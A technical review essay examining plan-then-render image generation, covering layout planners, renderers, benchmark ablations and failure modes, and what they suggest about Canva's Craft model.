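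The same exactness makes the lettering stiff. *TextDiffuser-2* criticizes the original for limiting the range of text styles by fixing the position of every character in a mask. If the mask contains "Slow mornings" in a plain upright font, the renderer has little freedom to paint it as a loose brush script. *TextDiffuser-2* also found the original's layouts unattractive and attributed this to the small transformer that produced them. It uses two language models instead, one of them to plan the layout. *TextDiffuser-RL* (2025), a later system in the same line, reports that *TextDiffuser-2* beat the original on the original's own benchmark.

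### Steering attention while the image forms

The three methods described so far train the renderer to follow plans. Lian and colleagues instead left Stable Diffusion unchanged and intervened while it generated the image.

Their method uses the attention weights, which record how strongly each spot in the image draws on each word of the prompt. If the spots that attend to "cup" are mostly inside the cup's box, the cup will probably appear there. Before each step, the program calculates a penalty:

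penalty = 4 × (strongest attention to "cup" outside the box) − (strongest attention inside the box)

Each "strongest attention" is an average over the highest values. If it is 0.3 inside the box and 0.2 outside, the penalty is 0.5. The program calculates a small change to the noisy image that would reduce the penalty, and makes that change before the network removes some noise. Once the values reach 0.6 inside and 0.05 outside, the penalty is −0.4 and the cup is much closer to the right place.

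This works poorly when a poster has two cups side by side, because the word "cup" attracts attention in both boxes and nothing keeps the objects apart. Lian and colleagues therefore generate each object separately against the planned background. They then cut the objects out and paste them into a shared noisy image during the early steps, and the model blends everything in the later steps. A scene with four objects takes four preliminary runs and a final one.

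On 400 prompts, accuracy rose from 37% for plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 77% with this method. Part of that gain came not from boxes but from the quarter of prompts that told the model to leave something out. For those, the language model wrote a list of things to avoid, which gave a perfect score with every renderer. On the other three tasks, average accuracy rose from about 40% to 69%. Eleven people also compared pairs of images for ten prompts, with one image in each pair made by a version of the method that included GLIGEN's layers. They preferred that version for matching the prompt in 88% of their answers. For natural-looking composition, the two were nearly tied at 35% to 32%, and the remaining answers were "no difference".

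Lian and colleagues also gave the same planner's layouts to several renderers, which separates the effect of the conditioning method from the quality of the plan:

| Renderer | Right number | Right attributes | Right positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDiffusion (denoises regions separately) | 30% | 42% | 36% |
| Backward Guidance (steers attention) | 42% | 36% | 61% |
| BoxDiff (steers attention) | 32% | 55% | 62% |
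| GLIGEN (box tokens) | 57% | 57% | 45% |
| Lian and colleagues' method | 62% | 65% | 79% |
| Their method with GLIGEN's layers | 86% | 69% | 67% |
| *Layouts before rendering* | *97%* | *100%* | *99%* |

With nearly perfect plans, the share of images with the right number of objects ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on how well the renderer followed the plan.

The exact ranking is less reliable. Feng and colleagues also compared GLIGEN with Backward Guidance on identical layouts, and GLIGEN scored higher on positions, 53% to 31%. In the table above, GLIGEN scored lower, 45% to 61%. The two groups used different prompts and object detectors, and either could account for the reversal.

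### What has replaced the 2023 systems

All four systems improved on versions of Stable Diffusion that are now out of date. Those models put objects in the right relation less than a third of the time, whereas GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 passed about 97% of the spatial and attribute checks described earlier. Planning can't add 40 percentage points to a score that is already close to 100, so the size of the 2023 gains doesn't show how much a planner contributes to Craft.

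The methods have lasted better than the scores. Language models have largely replaced small, specialized layout networks, as they did between the two versions of TextDiffuser. GLIGEN's inserted layers suited a frozen U-Net, but many newer transformers process text and image tokens in a single sequence, so a plan can be added to that sequence. UTDesign's text model, for example, places information about letter shapes and style directly beside the noisy image tokens. Planning and rendering have also become less separate. *Planning and Rendering in Concert* (2026), for example, fuses an autoregressive layout model with a diffusion model.

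### Which routes could fit Craft

Canva's description of the planning stage, as EconoTimes reports it, is consistent with all four routes, though some fit the other known facts better.

Sending the plan as text requires the fewest assumptions, because it works whether Craft's plans contain coordinates or only phrases such as "headline above cup". Text can also describe the visual hierarchy, which Canva lists among the planner's decisions. None of the four 2023 systems gave its renderer a separate value for prominence. If Craft used only boxes or masks, the planner would have to express the hierarchy through size and position, and could not directly specify that the cup should have the strongest contrast.

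Box tokens would require coordinates, and only one report on Craft mentions coordinates. Canva built the model from scratch, so it could have trained the renderer with box tokens from the start instead of adding them to a frozen network.

Drawn masks would suit Canva's templates if Canva trained on the editable files. Software could export an exact mask for every headline and logo, and it could draw letters in any script for which Canva has a font, which would help a model that supports 55 languages. The drawback would be the stiffness that *TextDiffuser-2* criticized, unless the renderer were trained to use the mask as a loose guide.

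Attention steering is the least likely to be Craft's main method. It appeals mostly because it needs no training, which matters less to Canva because it trained its own model. It also slows rendering by adding a calculation before each step it steers, and Canva is working on faster versions. Canva could still use it alongside another method, as Lian and colleagues did with GLIGEN's layers.

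## Controlled experiments on planning before rendering

The 2023 experiments could not fully separate the value of a plan from the effect of the extra training that came with it, and newer work has even more factors to separate. Developers who add a planner to an image generator usually also train the renderer further, have a large language model interpret the prompt, and give the renderer a much longer description. The system often does more computing for each image, too. Any of these changes could improve the picture without a plan.

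DuetGen, from *Planning and Rendering in Concert*, is the published system closest to Craft's reported design. It pairs a planner with a diffusion renderer. Its experiments include no run without a plan, so they mostly show what makes a plan usable. Chen and colleagues at ByteDance provide the cleanest comparison of plans with ordinary prose, but their plans describe lighting, materials and many other things besides layout.

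### A planner and a renderer trained together

DuetGen makes images that contain a lot of text. Its planner is Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and its renderer is a diffusion transformer with about 4 billion (one passage of the paper gives 6 billion). The renderer was first trained to make general images from captioned pictures (the paper gives both 600,000 and 15 million as the number of pictures). The two models were then trained together on about 6.3 million images with text, each labeled with the wording and position of every piece of text.

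The plan is a list of bounding boxes, each paired with the words that belong in it. For the café poster, it would contain a box for "Slow mornings" and another for "Flat white $4", but none for the cup, so the renderer would have to place the cup using the prompt alone. DuetGen therefore plans only the lettering, whereas Craft reportedly plans the whole composition.

Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

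total loss = plan loss + rendering loss + 0.1 × box loss

The planner writes its plan one token at a time, and the plan loss measures how improbable it finds the correct plan:

plan loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The rendering loss is the usual squared error of a diffusion model, except that errors inside a text box count 1.2 times as much as errors elsewhere. A price in small type covers very little of a poster, so without the extra weight a network could garble it and still have a low average error.

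The box loss is needed because the renderer receives the planner's internal states rather than the planned coordinates as numbers. These states are the vectors that the language model computes at each token of the prompt and the plan. Training passes the error backward through the network, and an error cannot pass through the choice of one token over another. Internal states vary continuously, so a mistake in the picture can lead to a small correction in the planner. They can also carry context, such as which words belong to which box.

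However, these vectors may not represent positions clearly. During training, a small additional network estimates each box from the states at its four coordinates. The box loss is the average absolute difference between the estimated and true coordinates. The network's only purpose is to train the planner to keep positions easy to read from its internal states. The renderer never receives the estimates, and the finished system doesn't use the additional network.

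The most informative ablation changed which losses updated the planner and kept the renderer's training the same. The test used prompts that each asked for four pieces of text, taken from CVTG-2K, a benchmark for images with several pieces of text. Overlap directly measures how closely the rendered text follows the plan. It is the area shared by the planned box and the rendered text's box, divided by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

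| Losses that updated the planner | Position error in the planner's states | Overlap of planned and rendered text | Correct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (planner frozen) | 90.5 pixels | 0.49 | 70.3% |
| Rendering | 151.5 pixels | 0.31 | 67.9% |
| Rendering and plan | 147.3 pixels | 0.35 | 68.3% |
| Rendering, plan and box | 5.1 pixels | 0.92 | 83.1% |

Joint training with the rendering loss alone made the planner's states a less accurate record of where the text belonged, and adding the plan loss barely helped. Adding the box loss cut the position error to half a percent of the image's width, and the share of correct words rose by almost 15 percentage points. Clear positions evidently help with spelling as well as placement.

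All four versions had a plan, so that difference doesn't measure the value of planning. In three of them, the positions were hard to read from the vectors that the renderer received. A renderer trained without any plan might have done better than those three.

*Planning and Rendering in Concert* also tested whether a bigger planner could make up for separate training. A 2-billion-parameter planner, frozen while the renderer trained, produced 63.4% correct words and an overlap of 0.66. A frozen 9-billion-parameter planner reached 69.4% and 0.72, still well short of the jointly trained 2-billion-parameter one. A larger language model therefore doesn't explain DuetGen's scores. Joint training may not fully explain them either, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the separate planners were trained with the box loss.

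The researchers ran two further tests of whether the renderer uses the plan. In the first, they moved every planned box by about a third of its diagonal and regenerated the images with the same prompts, words and starting noise. The text moved too, and its overlap with the new boxes was 0.904, compared with 0.918 for the original plans. Word accuracy hardly changed.

The second test compared DuetGen with and without an attention boost. In the middle steps of generation, the boost strengthens the link between the patches inside a text box and the part of the plan that describes that box. It raised accuracy on a benchmark of styled text from 61.7% to 69.9%. The trained model was the same in both cases, so the gain came from applying the plan more strongly.

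Giving text extra weight during training had a larger effect, raising accuracy on the same benchmark from 48.3% to 69.9%. This technique needs boxes only for the training images, so a single-pass model could use it too, which means that some of DuetGen's skill at lettering doesn't depend on planning.

### Plans compared with prose

Chen and colleagues studied plans for the whole picture. Each plan is a JSON file that lists, in order, the aspect ratio, a sentence about the image's intent, a description of the scene and the elements. Each element has a short description, a box on a grid from 0 to 999, and details such as color, material and pose. It can also have a depth, from 0 for the nearest to 255 for the farthest, which would determine whether the café poster's steam passes in front of the headline.

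It makes sense to put the aspect ratio first because a planner that writes from beginning to end must settle the canvas's shape before it can choose sensible boxes. The grid runs from 0 to 999 in both directions whatever the shape of the canvas, so a box 500 units on each side is square on a square canvas and wide on a 16:9 one. Software then uses the ratio to set the canvas and removes it from the plan before the renderer receives the rest.

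The planner also reasons in words before it writes the file, in five stages: relevant knowledge, the reasoning that the request calls for, the aspect ratio, the composition, and the layout. To teach this, Chen and colleagues had a model look at finished pictures and explain how someone with only the prompt could have arrived at each plan. They rejected about two-thirds of these explanations, most often for including details the prompt didn't justify, and kept 50,182 for training. Adding this reasoning raised the score for image structure, as judged by GPT-5.4, from 6.27 to 6.75 out of 10, but the score for matching the prompt fell from 8.47 to 8.36.

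#### Information and length

A plan of this kind can run to more than a thousand tokens, so a planned system might do better simply because its captions are longer. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained the same model 15 times on the same images, changing only the captions. The model was BAGEL, an open model with 7 billion parameters that handles both text and images. They also measured how much each caption revealed about its image:

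information = log p(caption | image) − log p(caption | no image)

A separate vision-language model estimates the caption's probability with and without the image. If seeing the image makes a caption much easier to predict, the caption contains a lot of information about that image. Padding adds little, since a phrase such as "a beautifully arranged scene" is about as predictable without the image as with it.

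Prose captions contained almost the same information however long they were, and longer ones did not improve the training loss. The plans behaved differently. Chen and colleagues started with the full plan for each image and deleted groups of fields to make simpler versions:

| Caption | Average tokens | Information | Training loss | GenEval2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most detailed prose | – | 112.5 | 0.4454 | – |
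| Plan with basic fields | 447 | 111.6 | 0.4466 | 46.8 |
| + bounding boxes | 542 | 128.3 | 0.4438 | 48.7 |
| + scene | 647 | 141.5 | 0.4428 | 49.7 |
| + dynamic attributes | 803 | 164.8 | 0.4407 | 52.9 |
| + depth and relationships | 1,062 | 191.8 | 0.4384 | 55.2 |
| + photography of each element | 1,374 | 210.5 | 0.4370 | 57.7 |

GenEval2 tests whether an image meets all of a prompt's requirements. For these tests, Gemini 3 Pro wrote one full plan per prompt, and a program deleted fields to make the simpler versions. Every score in the last column is therefore based on plans from the same language model.

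In the second row, a JSON plan without boxes had a slightly higher loss than prose, so the format alone did not help the renderer. Adding boxes produced the largest single drop in loss, 0.0028, which is about eight times the typical variation within a run. But boxes contributed only 1.9 of the 10.9 points gained on GenEval2. Most of the improvement in the images came from fields that describe the picture more fully, many of which have little to do with layout.

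The order in which the fields are added also matters. When Chen and colleagues removed one group at a time from the full plan, removing the scene raised the loss by 0.0035, while removing the boxes raised it by only 0.0014, possibly because the statements about relationships refer to elements by their boxes, so some coordinates may have remained. Removing depth barely changed the loss, perhaps because few images depend on it.

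Across all 15 runs, the loss followed a simple line:

training loss ≈ 0.4549 − 0.0000845 × information

The formula gives 0.4371 for the full plan, and the measured value was 0.4370. The formula is an empirical fit for one model and one training recipe, and each version was trained only once, but the fit is still good evidence that the gains came from the plans' content, not their length.

This helps interpret an earlier experiment by Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues (2025), in *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words*. They trained a small model of about a billion parameters twice on the same images, once with short captions and once with structured captions that averaged 1,160 tokens. After 100,000 steps, the FID (lower is better) was 34.0 with short captions and 19.0 with structured ones. However, the structured captions were longer, more detailed and more consistent all at once. If each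 model received test captions like its training captions, the second model also had far more information about the pictures used in the comparison.

The experiment was part of the work on FIBO, a model from the image-generation company Bria. FIBO has a language model expand a short prompt into JSON of 1,000 words or more, then generates the image from that JSON. The JSON includes each object's size and position, so it works as a composition plan, but it also specifies the lighting, the camera and the depth of field. The FID result doesn't show which of these mattered.

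Reve's *The Layout Bet* (2026) describes a commercial model that divides an image into regions and plans them before rendering. When the model reconstructed existing images, similarity to the originals rose from 0.865 with no regions to 0.905 with 10 and 0.929 with 50, so the first 10 regions added more than the next 40. These are Reve's own figures, and they have the same confound as Bria's because more regions also mean a longer description.

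#### A matched comparison on Qwen-Image

Chen and colleagues built their full system on Alibaba's Qwen-Image, and their results show roughly where its gains came from. Qwen-Image scored 33.8 on GenEval2 with unmodified prompts. A newer version with Alibaba's official prompt enhancer scored 52.8. When they retrained the renderer on prose captions and paired it with a planner trained to write such captions, the score rose to 56.2. When they trained both on structured plans instead, it reached 72.5.

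The last two systems had the same images, starting models and training budgets, so the 16.3-point difference between them is the best available estimate of what the plans added. The planned system scored 38.7 points higher than plain Qwen-Image, but about half of that gap came from the prompt enhancer and the newer version of the model, and 3.4 points came from retraining.

Even the 16.3 points reflect more than the effect of a layout. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of plans and prose changes the captions' content as well as their organization. Both kinds of caption drew on the same analysis of each image, but the prose included much less of the information being measured.

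Plans did not help much when the language model had no training in writing them. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to rewrite prompts either as prose or as plans, and gave the results to the same renderer. With all four models, plans led to images that matched the prompt slightly better but scored slightly lower for structure and on DPG-Bench. When an AI judge compared the images with a common baseline, its net preference was higher for plans by only two or three prompts out of 150.

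The choice of planner made a far bigger difference. With the renderer and plan format fixed, increasing the size of an untrained Qwen3.5 planner from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters raised accuracy on GenEval++, another test of prompt following, from 46.4% to 86.8%. A very large language model therefore gives a planned system an advantage, unrelated to boxes, over a single-pass model. Training also raised the 397-billion-parameter planner's structure score, from 4.86 to 7.60 after all stages.

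Gains from extra computation at generation time can also be mistaken for gains from planning. Chen and colleagues tested a loop in which a judge inspects each image and sends the plan back for revision. Eight rounds raised the untrained planner's structure score from 4.86 to 6.11, but the trained planner scored 7.60 on its first attempt. The main comparison didn't use this loop, so it doesn't account for the 16.3 points.

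### Planning one step at a time

Meta's method plans less at the start and more along the way, in a cycle of planning, sketching, inspecting and refining. In *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BAGEL to work this way on about 62,000 examples: 32,000 step-by-step constructions, 15,000 checks of the written instructions against the prompt, and 15,000 checks of images against the instructions. The overall GenEval score rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The score for position rose from 0.51 to 0.72 and the score for matching colors to objects from 0.56 to 0.69, while counting stayed about the same.

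In the ablations, training only on examples of step-by-step construction raised the model's position score to 0.66 but lowered its counting score from 0.76 to 0.61. Adding training on the two kinds of checks brought counting back to 0.75 and raised position to 0.72. Building an image in stages thus accounted for most of the improvement in position. Counting may have suffered because adding objects over several rounds gives a model more chances to duplicate or lose one.

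Several things besides planning could have contributed to the overall gain:

- The training images came from another generator, FLUX.1 Kontext, and a GPT model filtered them. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their system with a BAGEL fine-tuned on the finished images alone, which would have shown how much this new material helped by itself.
- The staged model used an average of 131 denoising steps per image, and the single-round baselines used about 50. A fairer rival might generate two or three images and pick the best.
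- The baseline of 0.77 is the researchers' own rerun of BAGEL. Chen and colleagues list a score of 0.82 for the model, and 0.88 when it reasons in words first. Against those figures, the gain is one point or none.

A similar complication affects WISE, a benchmark that tests knowledge of subjects such as culture, physics and chemistry. Zhang and colleagues report an increase from 0.70 to 0.76. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), the paper that introduced BAGEL, describes a WISE evaluation in which the model already reasoned in words before drawing. Chen and colleagues list 0.52 for BAGEL without that reasoning. Reasoning in words therefore accounts for 0.18 of the 0.24-point increase from 0.52 to 0.76, and the staged cycle accounts for 0.06.

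Reasoning in words can also make composition worse. On CoReBench, which tests composition and reasoning separately, Chen and colleagues report that BAGEL's reasoning score rose from 34.1 to 41.9 when it reasoned in words, but its composition score fell from 46.4 to 39.6.

A good plan is of little use, and can do harm, if the renderer hasn't been trained on plans of that kind. In the clearest negative result, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write step-by-step instructions for the original BAGEL, which had not learned to turn partial instructions into stable intermediate images. The GenEval score fell from 0.77 to 0.60. GPT-4o was more useful as a critic, raising the score to 0.80 with a single round of corrections.

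### Placing text on a finished background

UTDesign, the system by Zhao and colleagues, plans the placement of text after generating the background. An image model such as FLUX first makes the background. A vision-language model then examines it and chooses a box for each line of text, then one for each character. Finally, the text model draws the letters on a transparent layer, which software places over the background. Because the vision-language model sees the background before choosing the boxes, it can avoid details that could not have been predicted, such as a patch of steam.

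The researchers tested three versions of the planner. Before any special training, its line boxes had an average overlap of 0.05 with those in real designs. Fine-tuning on real layouts raised this to 0.36, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.52. Better plans led to finished designs that looked more like real ones, with FID falling from 23.8 to 10.1 and then to 8.1.

The overlap score slightly overstates how well the last stage worked, because the reinforcement learning rewarded overlap directly. It also treats the original designer's layout as the only right answer. Another part of the reward favored boxes of similar size, which suits the letters within a line but would not suit a poster whose headline should be much larger than its price.

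On the researchers' own benchmark of English and Chinese designs, UTDesign's text accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4o and 48.9% for Seedream 3.0. Both of those models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. UTDesign scored higher because less of the text in its images was wrong or unrequested. GPT-4o rendered about as much of the requested text as UTDesign (91%), and Seedream rendered more (96%). A separate layer that contains only the planned words is a natural way to reduce stray text, but the experiment doesn't separate the layer's effect from that of UTDesign's specialized training on fonts.

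### Lettering, placement and overall look

The matched comparison on Qwen-Image also has results for individual skills. The first three rows are from CoReBench and the last two are from GenEval, and all scores are out of 100. The models in the last two columns had matched training, so the difference between them is the fairest measure of what the plans added.

| Skill | Original prompt | Official prompt enhancer | Retrained with prose | Retrained with plans |
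|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the image | 85.5 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| Several objects | 81.4 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 83.8 |
| Relations between objects | 65.6 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| Position | 76 | 87 | 86 | 93 |
| Counting | 89 | 93 | 92 | 94 |

Plans scored higher than prose on every skill, but lettering was best with the original prompt. Lettering fell 20 points with the official enhancer, which suggests that rewriting the prompt was the problem, perhaps because a language model can obscure or change the wording when it elaborates on a request. The plans recovered about a third of the loss. The first column comes from a public leaderboard and an earlier version of Qwen-Image, so part of the difference may have other causes.

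DuetGen's results for lettering are more encouraging. On CVTG-2K, it rendered 82.9% of words correctly with about 6 billion parameters, nearly matching the 83.0% for Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion. Its accuracy stayed level even with five pieces of text in an image. Planning doesn't guarantee this, though. TextDiffuser-2 also plans its text, but its accuracy fell from 53% with two pieces of text to 8% with five. The renderer's ability to draw letters and follow the plan matters at least as much as having a plan.

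This makes it plausible that planning helps Craft render text accurately, especially on crowded designs such as menus, provided that the planner passes on the exact wording. The case is weaker for many of Craft's 55 languages. DuetGen trained mostly on English, and in Korean and Japanese it often produced a sensible composition with text in the right place but malformed characters. Planning could not correct these characters because the renderer had never learned their shapes properly.

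The evidence is most consistent for object placement. Position scores improved by 7 points in the matched comparison and by 21 in Meta's less controlled one, and scores for relations between objects improved by 5. Craft probably benefits less on simple requests, which leading models already handle well, and more on designs with many elements that depend on one another, such as infographics.

The evidence is weakest for overall look. In the DuetGen study, 20 people, some of them graphic designers, rated images for 50 prompts. They scored DuetGen above FLUX.1 [dev] for text quality (9.12 to 8.64 out of 10) and for how well the text fitted the scene (8.95 to 8.15), but slightly below it for visual appeal (8.75 to 8.92). UTDesign's user study also found a clear advantage in text accuracy, but overall quality comparable to that of its commercial rivals. Neither study compared a planned system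 with an otherwise identical unplanned one.

Chen and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred images made from fuller plans. The net preference for the full plan over the most basic one was 26%, and boxes alone accounted for 8%. But an AI judge's preferences may differ from a designer's, and none of these experiments measured whether people noticed the elements in the intended order. The experiments therefore give little basis for predicting how much a planner improves the look of Craft's designs.

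How well Craft follows its plans also depends on how Canva trained the two models. Three results from the experiments suggest that simply connecting a planner to a renderer may not work well. DuetGen's separately trained planners had much lower plan fidelity, untrained language models gained almost nothing from writing plans, and BAGEL got worse when GPT-4o planned for it. Canva trained Craft itself, so it was well placed to avoid these problems, but it has not disclosed whether it trained the planner and renderer together.

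## Where plan-then-render systems fail

Researchers can tell whether the planner or the renderer caused an error only if they can read the plan. In the most informative tests, they also change the plan and generate the image again.

Gonuguntla did both with GoT-R1-1B, the smaller of two models trained to plan before drawing in *GoT-R1* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2025). A single network writes the boxes and then draws the image, so "planner" and "renderer" here refer to its two stages.

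### Scoring the plan and the image separately

Gonuguntla used 300 prompts about position, such as "a cat on the top of a sofa", and measured three things:

- Plan accuracy is the share of plans that match the prompt. A program reads the boxes and checks whether their centers are in the requested relation, so this needs no image.
- Plan fidelity compares the image with the plan. An object detector finds the objects, and the program calculates how much each detected box overlaps the planned one. It also checks whether the objects are in the planned relation, even if the plan was wrong.
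- Final accuracy is the share of images in which the detected objects are in the relation that the prompt requested.

If the plan wrongly puts the cat under the sofa and the renderer draws it there, the image follows the plan exactly but is still wrong.

The planner made mistakes more often than the renderer departed from the plan. Of the 192 plans with a relation that the program could check, 79.7% were correct, while the renderer produced the planned relation in 93.8% of images. The average overlap between planned and detected boxes was 0.75 out of 1, and final accuracy was 75.0%.

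These figures depend on the detector, so Gonuguntla tested it by swapping the two boxes in each plan, which should make many images wrong. Final accuracy fell to 47.7%, but BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about pictures, scored the images with swapped boxes higher than the originals (68.1% against 61.8%). In a check on 240 images, the detector agreed with the majority of five human raters 81% of the time, and BLIP-VQA did so 57% of the time. Studies that score positions by asking a weak model yes-or-no questions may therefore misidentify which stage failed.

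GoT-R1 probably follows its plans so well because Duan and colleagues rewarded it for doing so. The reward in their reinforcement learning was the product of several scores, including the overlap between planned and detected boxes. When they rewarded only that overlap, the model's score for positions fell from 0.214 to 0.008 and its score for colors from 0.634 to 0.334. The reward no longer depended on whether the plans matched the prompt, and the renderer was faithfully following bad plans.

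### A bias toward the order of mention

The planner's mistakes were far from random:

| Wording of the prompt | Where the first-named object belongs | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| "on the left of" | Left | 97.8% |
| "on the top of" | Top | 89.5% |
| "on the bottom of" | Bottom | 73.7% |
| "on the right of" | Right | 55.1% |

Gonuguntla then reversed each prompt without changing its meaning, so that "a cat on the left of a dog" became "a dog on the right of a cat". The same arrangement was correct about 98% of the time when the prompt used "left" and about 54% when it used "right". Gonuguntla concludes that the planner tends to put the first-named object at the top left.

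The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because "on the right of" always puts the first-named object on the right. A planner that handled the word "right" badly would produce the same numbers. A sentence such as "to the right of the dog is a cat" would distinguish between the two explanations.

Prompts with no position words give better evidence for the effect of order. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave nine image models prompts such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". Their scores imply that the first-named subject appeared on the left in about 93% of images from OpenAI's GPT-Image and 90% from Google's Nano Banana, both early versions. This tendency can override common knowledge. Nano Banana arranged two things correctly 93% of the time when the prompt named them in their usual left-to-right order, but only 18% of the time when the prompt reversed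 that order, as with the 3 and the 9 on a clock face.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in web captions, so models probably learn it there. Planning makes this existing bias visible in the coordinates, where a program can correct it. Craft's planner could have a similar bias if its training prompts usually list a poster's elements from top to bottom.

### Why unfamiliar plans worked better

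Gonuguntla tested whether a renderer does best with plans like those it trained on by replacing the planner's plans with correct ones from an outside source. Some had large, well-separated boxes, and others copied the size and spacing of the planner's own boxes. The middle column below shows how familiar the plans were to the model, measured as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to their tokens.

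| Plan | Token probability | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 59% | 75.0% |
| Copy of the planner's style and boxes | 22% | 74.0% |
| Short text, well-separated boxes | 7% | 88.3% |
| Long text, well-separated boxes | 4% | 87.0% |
| Short text, boxes like the planner's | – | 78.0% |
| Long text, boxes like the planner's | – | 80.3% |

The least familiar plans produced the best images, apparently because their boxes were farther apart and not because they were unfamiliar. Their box centers were on average 0.54 of the canvas apart, compared with 0.26 in the planner's own plans. When Gonuguntla compared plans with similar spacing, the outside plans had no advantage. The renderer could evidently work with almost any wording, but it reproduced crowded layouts as faithfully as clear ones. Well-separated objects are also easier for the detector to score, which may account for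 some of the difference.

A plan can also satisfy the prompt but be hard to draw. In *When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?*, Han and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen-Image an adapter that accepts a region for each object. With regions from a language model, 169 of 192 images met all the requirements, compared with 190 when the regions were two identical squares in fixed positions. The language model understood the directions well, and all of its plans for a separate set of 512 tasks had passed an automatic check. Yet 20 of the 23 images that failed with its regions had missing, wrong or malformed objects. The sizes and shapes of the regions may have caused these failures, but a follow-up experiment was inconclusive.

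### Repairing the plan

Gonuguntla's most effective repair moved the planner's boxes without changing their sizes, the objects or the wording. Suppose the prompt asks for a cat to the left of a dog, but the plan centers the cat at 550 and the dog at 450 on a canvas 1,000 units wide. The program could move the cat to 400 and the dog to 600, which puts the cat on the left with a fifth of the canvas width between their centers.

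This raised final accuracy from 75.0% to 85.7%. Most of the gain came from the 39 plans that had the relation wrong, where accuracy rose by 64 percentage points. Spreading out the boxes in plans that were already correct added 3 to 5 points, which could be chance. Moving them farther apart than a fifth of the canvas did not help.

Asking the planner to try again was less effective. A program checked each plan and requested a new one if it failed, up to five times. A new plan took about 5 seconds, compared with about 18 for an image. Final accuracy rose from 77.3% to 82.3%, but the retries produced passing replacements for only 48 of the 71 failed plans. If each attempt had an independent 76% chance of passing, as first attempts did, five retries would have replaced practically all of them. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain prompts, as they would be if the planner were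 biased, and rewording those prompts might work better than repeating them.

Similar checks can catch other mistakes. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (2026) applied them to the system by Lian and colleagues as it planned pictures for arithmetic lessons. A program checked for the wrong number of objects, boxes that ran off the canvas, and plans it couldn't read. Better instructions and automatic retries reduced all three. This kind of repair works only for the parts of a prompt that a program can verify, which excludes requests like "make the poster feel calm".

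### When boxes and text disagree

After the boxes were swapped, the written part of each plan still described the old arrangement, and the renderer often combined the old and new arrangements. Some images contained the same object twice, and one fused a man with a giraffe. The images matched the swapped boxes 75.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for unaltered plans.

This problem had already misled Gonuguntla in an earlier version of the project. Some of the correct plans supplied from outside contained sentences that contradicted their boxes. The outside plans made the images worse, so the renderer seemed able to work only with its own planner. After Gonuguntla fixed the sentences and adopted the detector, the outside plans helped.

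*OverLayBench* (2025) found that renderers also fuse objects whose boxes overlap, even when the plan contains no contradiction. Designers overlap elements on purpose, for example by setting a headline over a photograph, so a system like Craft has to handle overlap well.

A conflict can also produce a clean image that ignores part of the request. Han and Zhang added a sentence to their prompts asking for a gap of at least 5% of the image between two objects. Without boxes, the sentence raised the number of successful images from 126 to 233 out of 288. With boxes only 1.25% apart, it raised the number from 46 to 66. Most of the images with tight boxes had the right objects in the right order, but the boxes largely overrode the instruction about the gap. An AI model made most of these measurements. If a Craft user asked for more space around a logo and the planner left the boxes close together,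 sending the full prompt to the renderer might not help much.

### Which stage to improve

The share of correct images depends on both stages:

correct images = p × f + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of plans that are correct, f is the share of correct plans that the renderer follows, and c is the share of wrong plans that still lead to a correct image. If 90% of plans are correct, the renderer follows 95% of them, and no wrong plan leads to a correct image, then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of images are correct. If a fifth of the wrong plans still lead to a correct image, the figure rises to 87.5%.

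With no rescues, a perfect planner would raise the result from 85.5% to 95%, while a perfect renderer would raise it only to 90%, so the planner is the better place to start. If 98% of plans were correct but the renderer followed only 85% of them, it would be better to start with the renderer, because perfecting it would add 14.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the planner.

For GoT-R1-1B, the formula gives 0.797 × 0.938 = 74.8%, almost exactly the measured 75.0%, although the match is partly luck because the percentages cover different sets of prompts. The larger GoT-R1-7B has a much better planner, whose plans passed a stricter check on the first attempt 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the small model. Its renderer followed 92% of plans. Neither stage was clearly weaker, and repairing the plans added only about 2 points, which could be chance.

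Renderers may correct more faulty plans than these figures suggest. *Think, Plan, Paint* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the layouts and images that a planning model called ATLAS produced from difficult spatial prompts. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 54.7 for its layouts and 72.3 for its images, and the version with 80 billion scored 84.3 and 91.2. If the renderer only copied the plans, its images should not score so much higher than the layouts. ATLAS's renderer also receives the prompt, so it could add an object that the plan had left out. The AI judge may also have scored bare boxes more harshly than finished pictures. The renderer did use the boxes, because when Liu and colleagues moved one to a neighboring position, the object appeared there about 90% of the time.

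Planning errors can also cancel the benefit of planning. Han and Zhang trained 18 pairs of small models to draw colored shapes. Each pair had one model with a planner and one without, trained with the same amount of computing. The models with a planner scored 0.722 for placing shapes correctly, slightly below the 0.738 of those without. With corrected positions and sizes in their plans, the models with a planner scored 0.752.

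The renderer is the weaker stage when plans contain only words. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, wrote plans for 20 simple scenes and tested which details reached the image. With BAGEL, stating an object's color in the plan raised the share of images with that color by 58 percentage points. Stating the number of objects added 17 points, and stating which object was on the left added 2. Moving the same sentences into the prompt barely helped, so the renderer followed these instructions poorly wherever they appeared. Xu and colleagues did not test plans with coordinates, but they expect systems that use them to behave differently.

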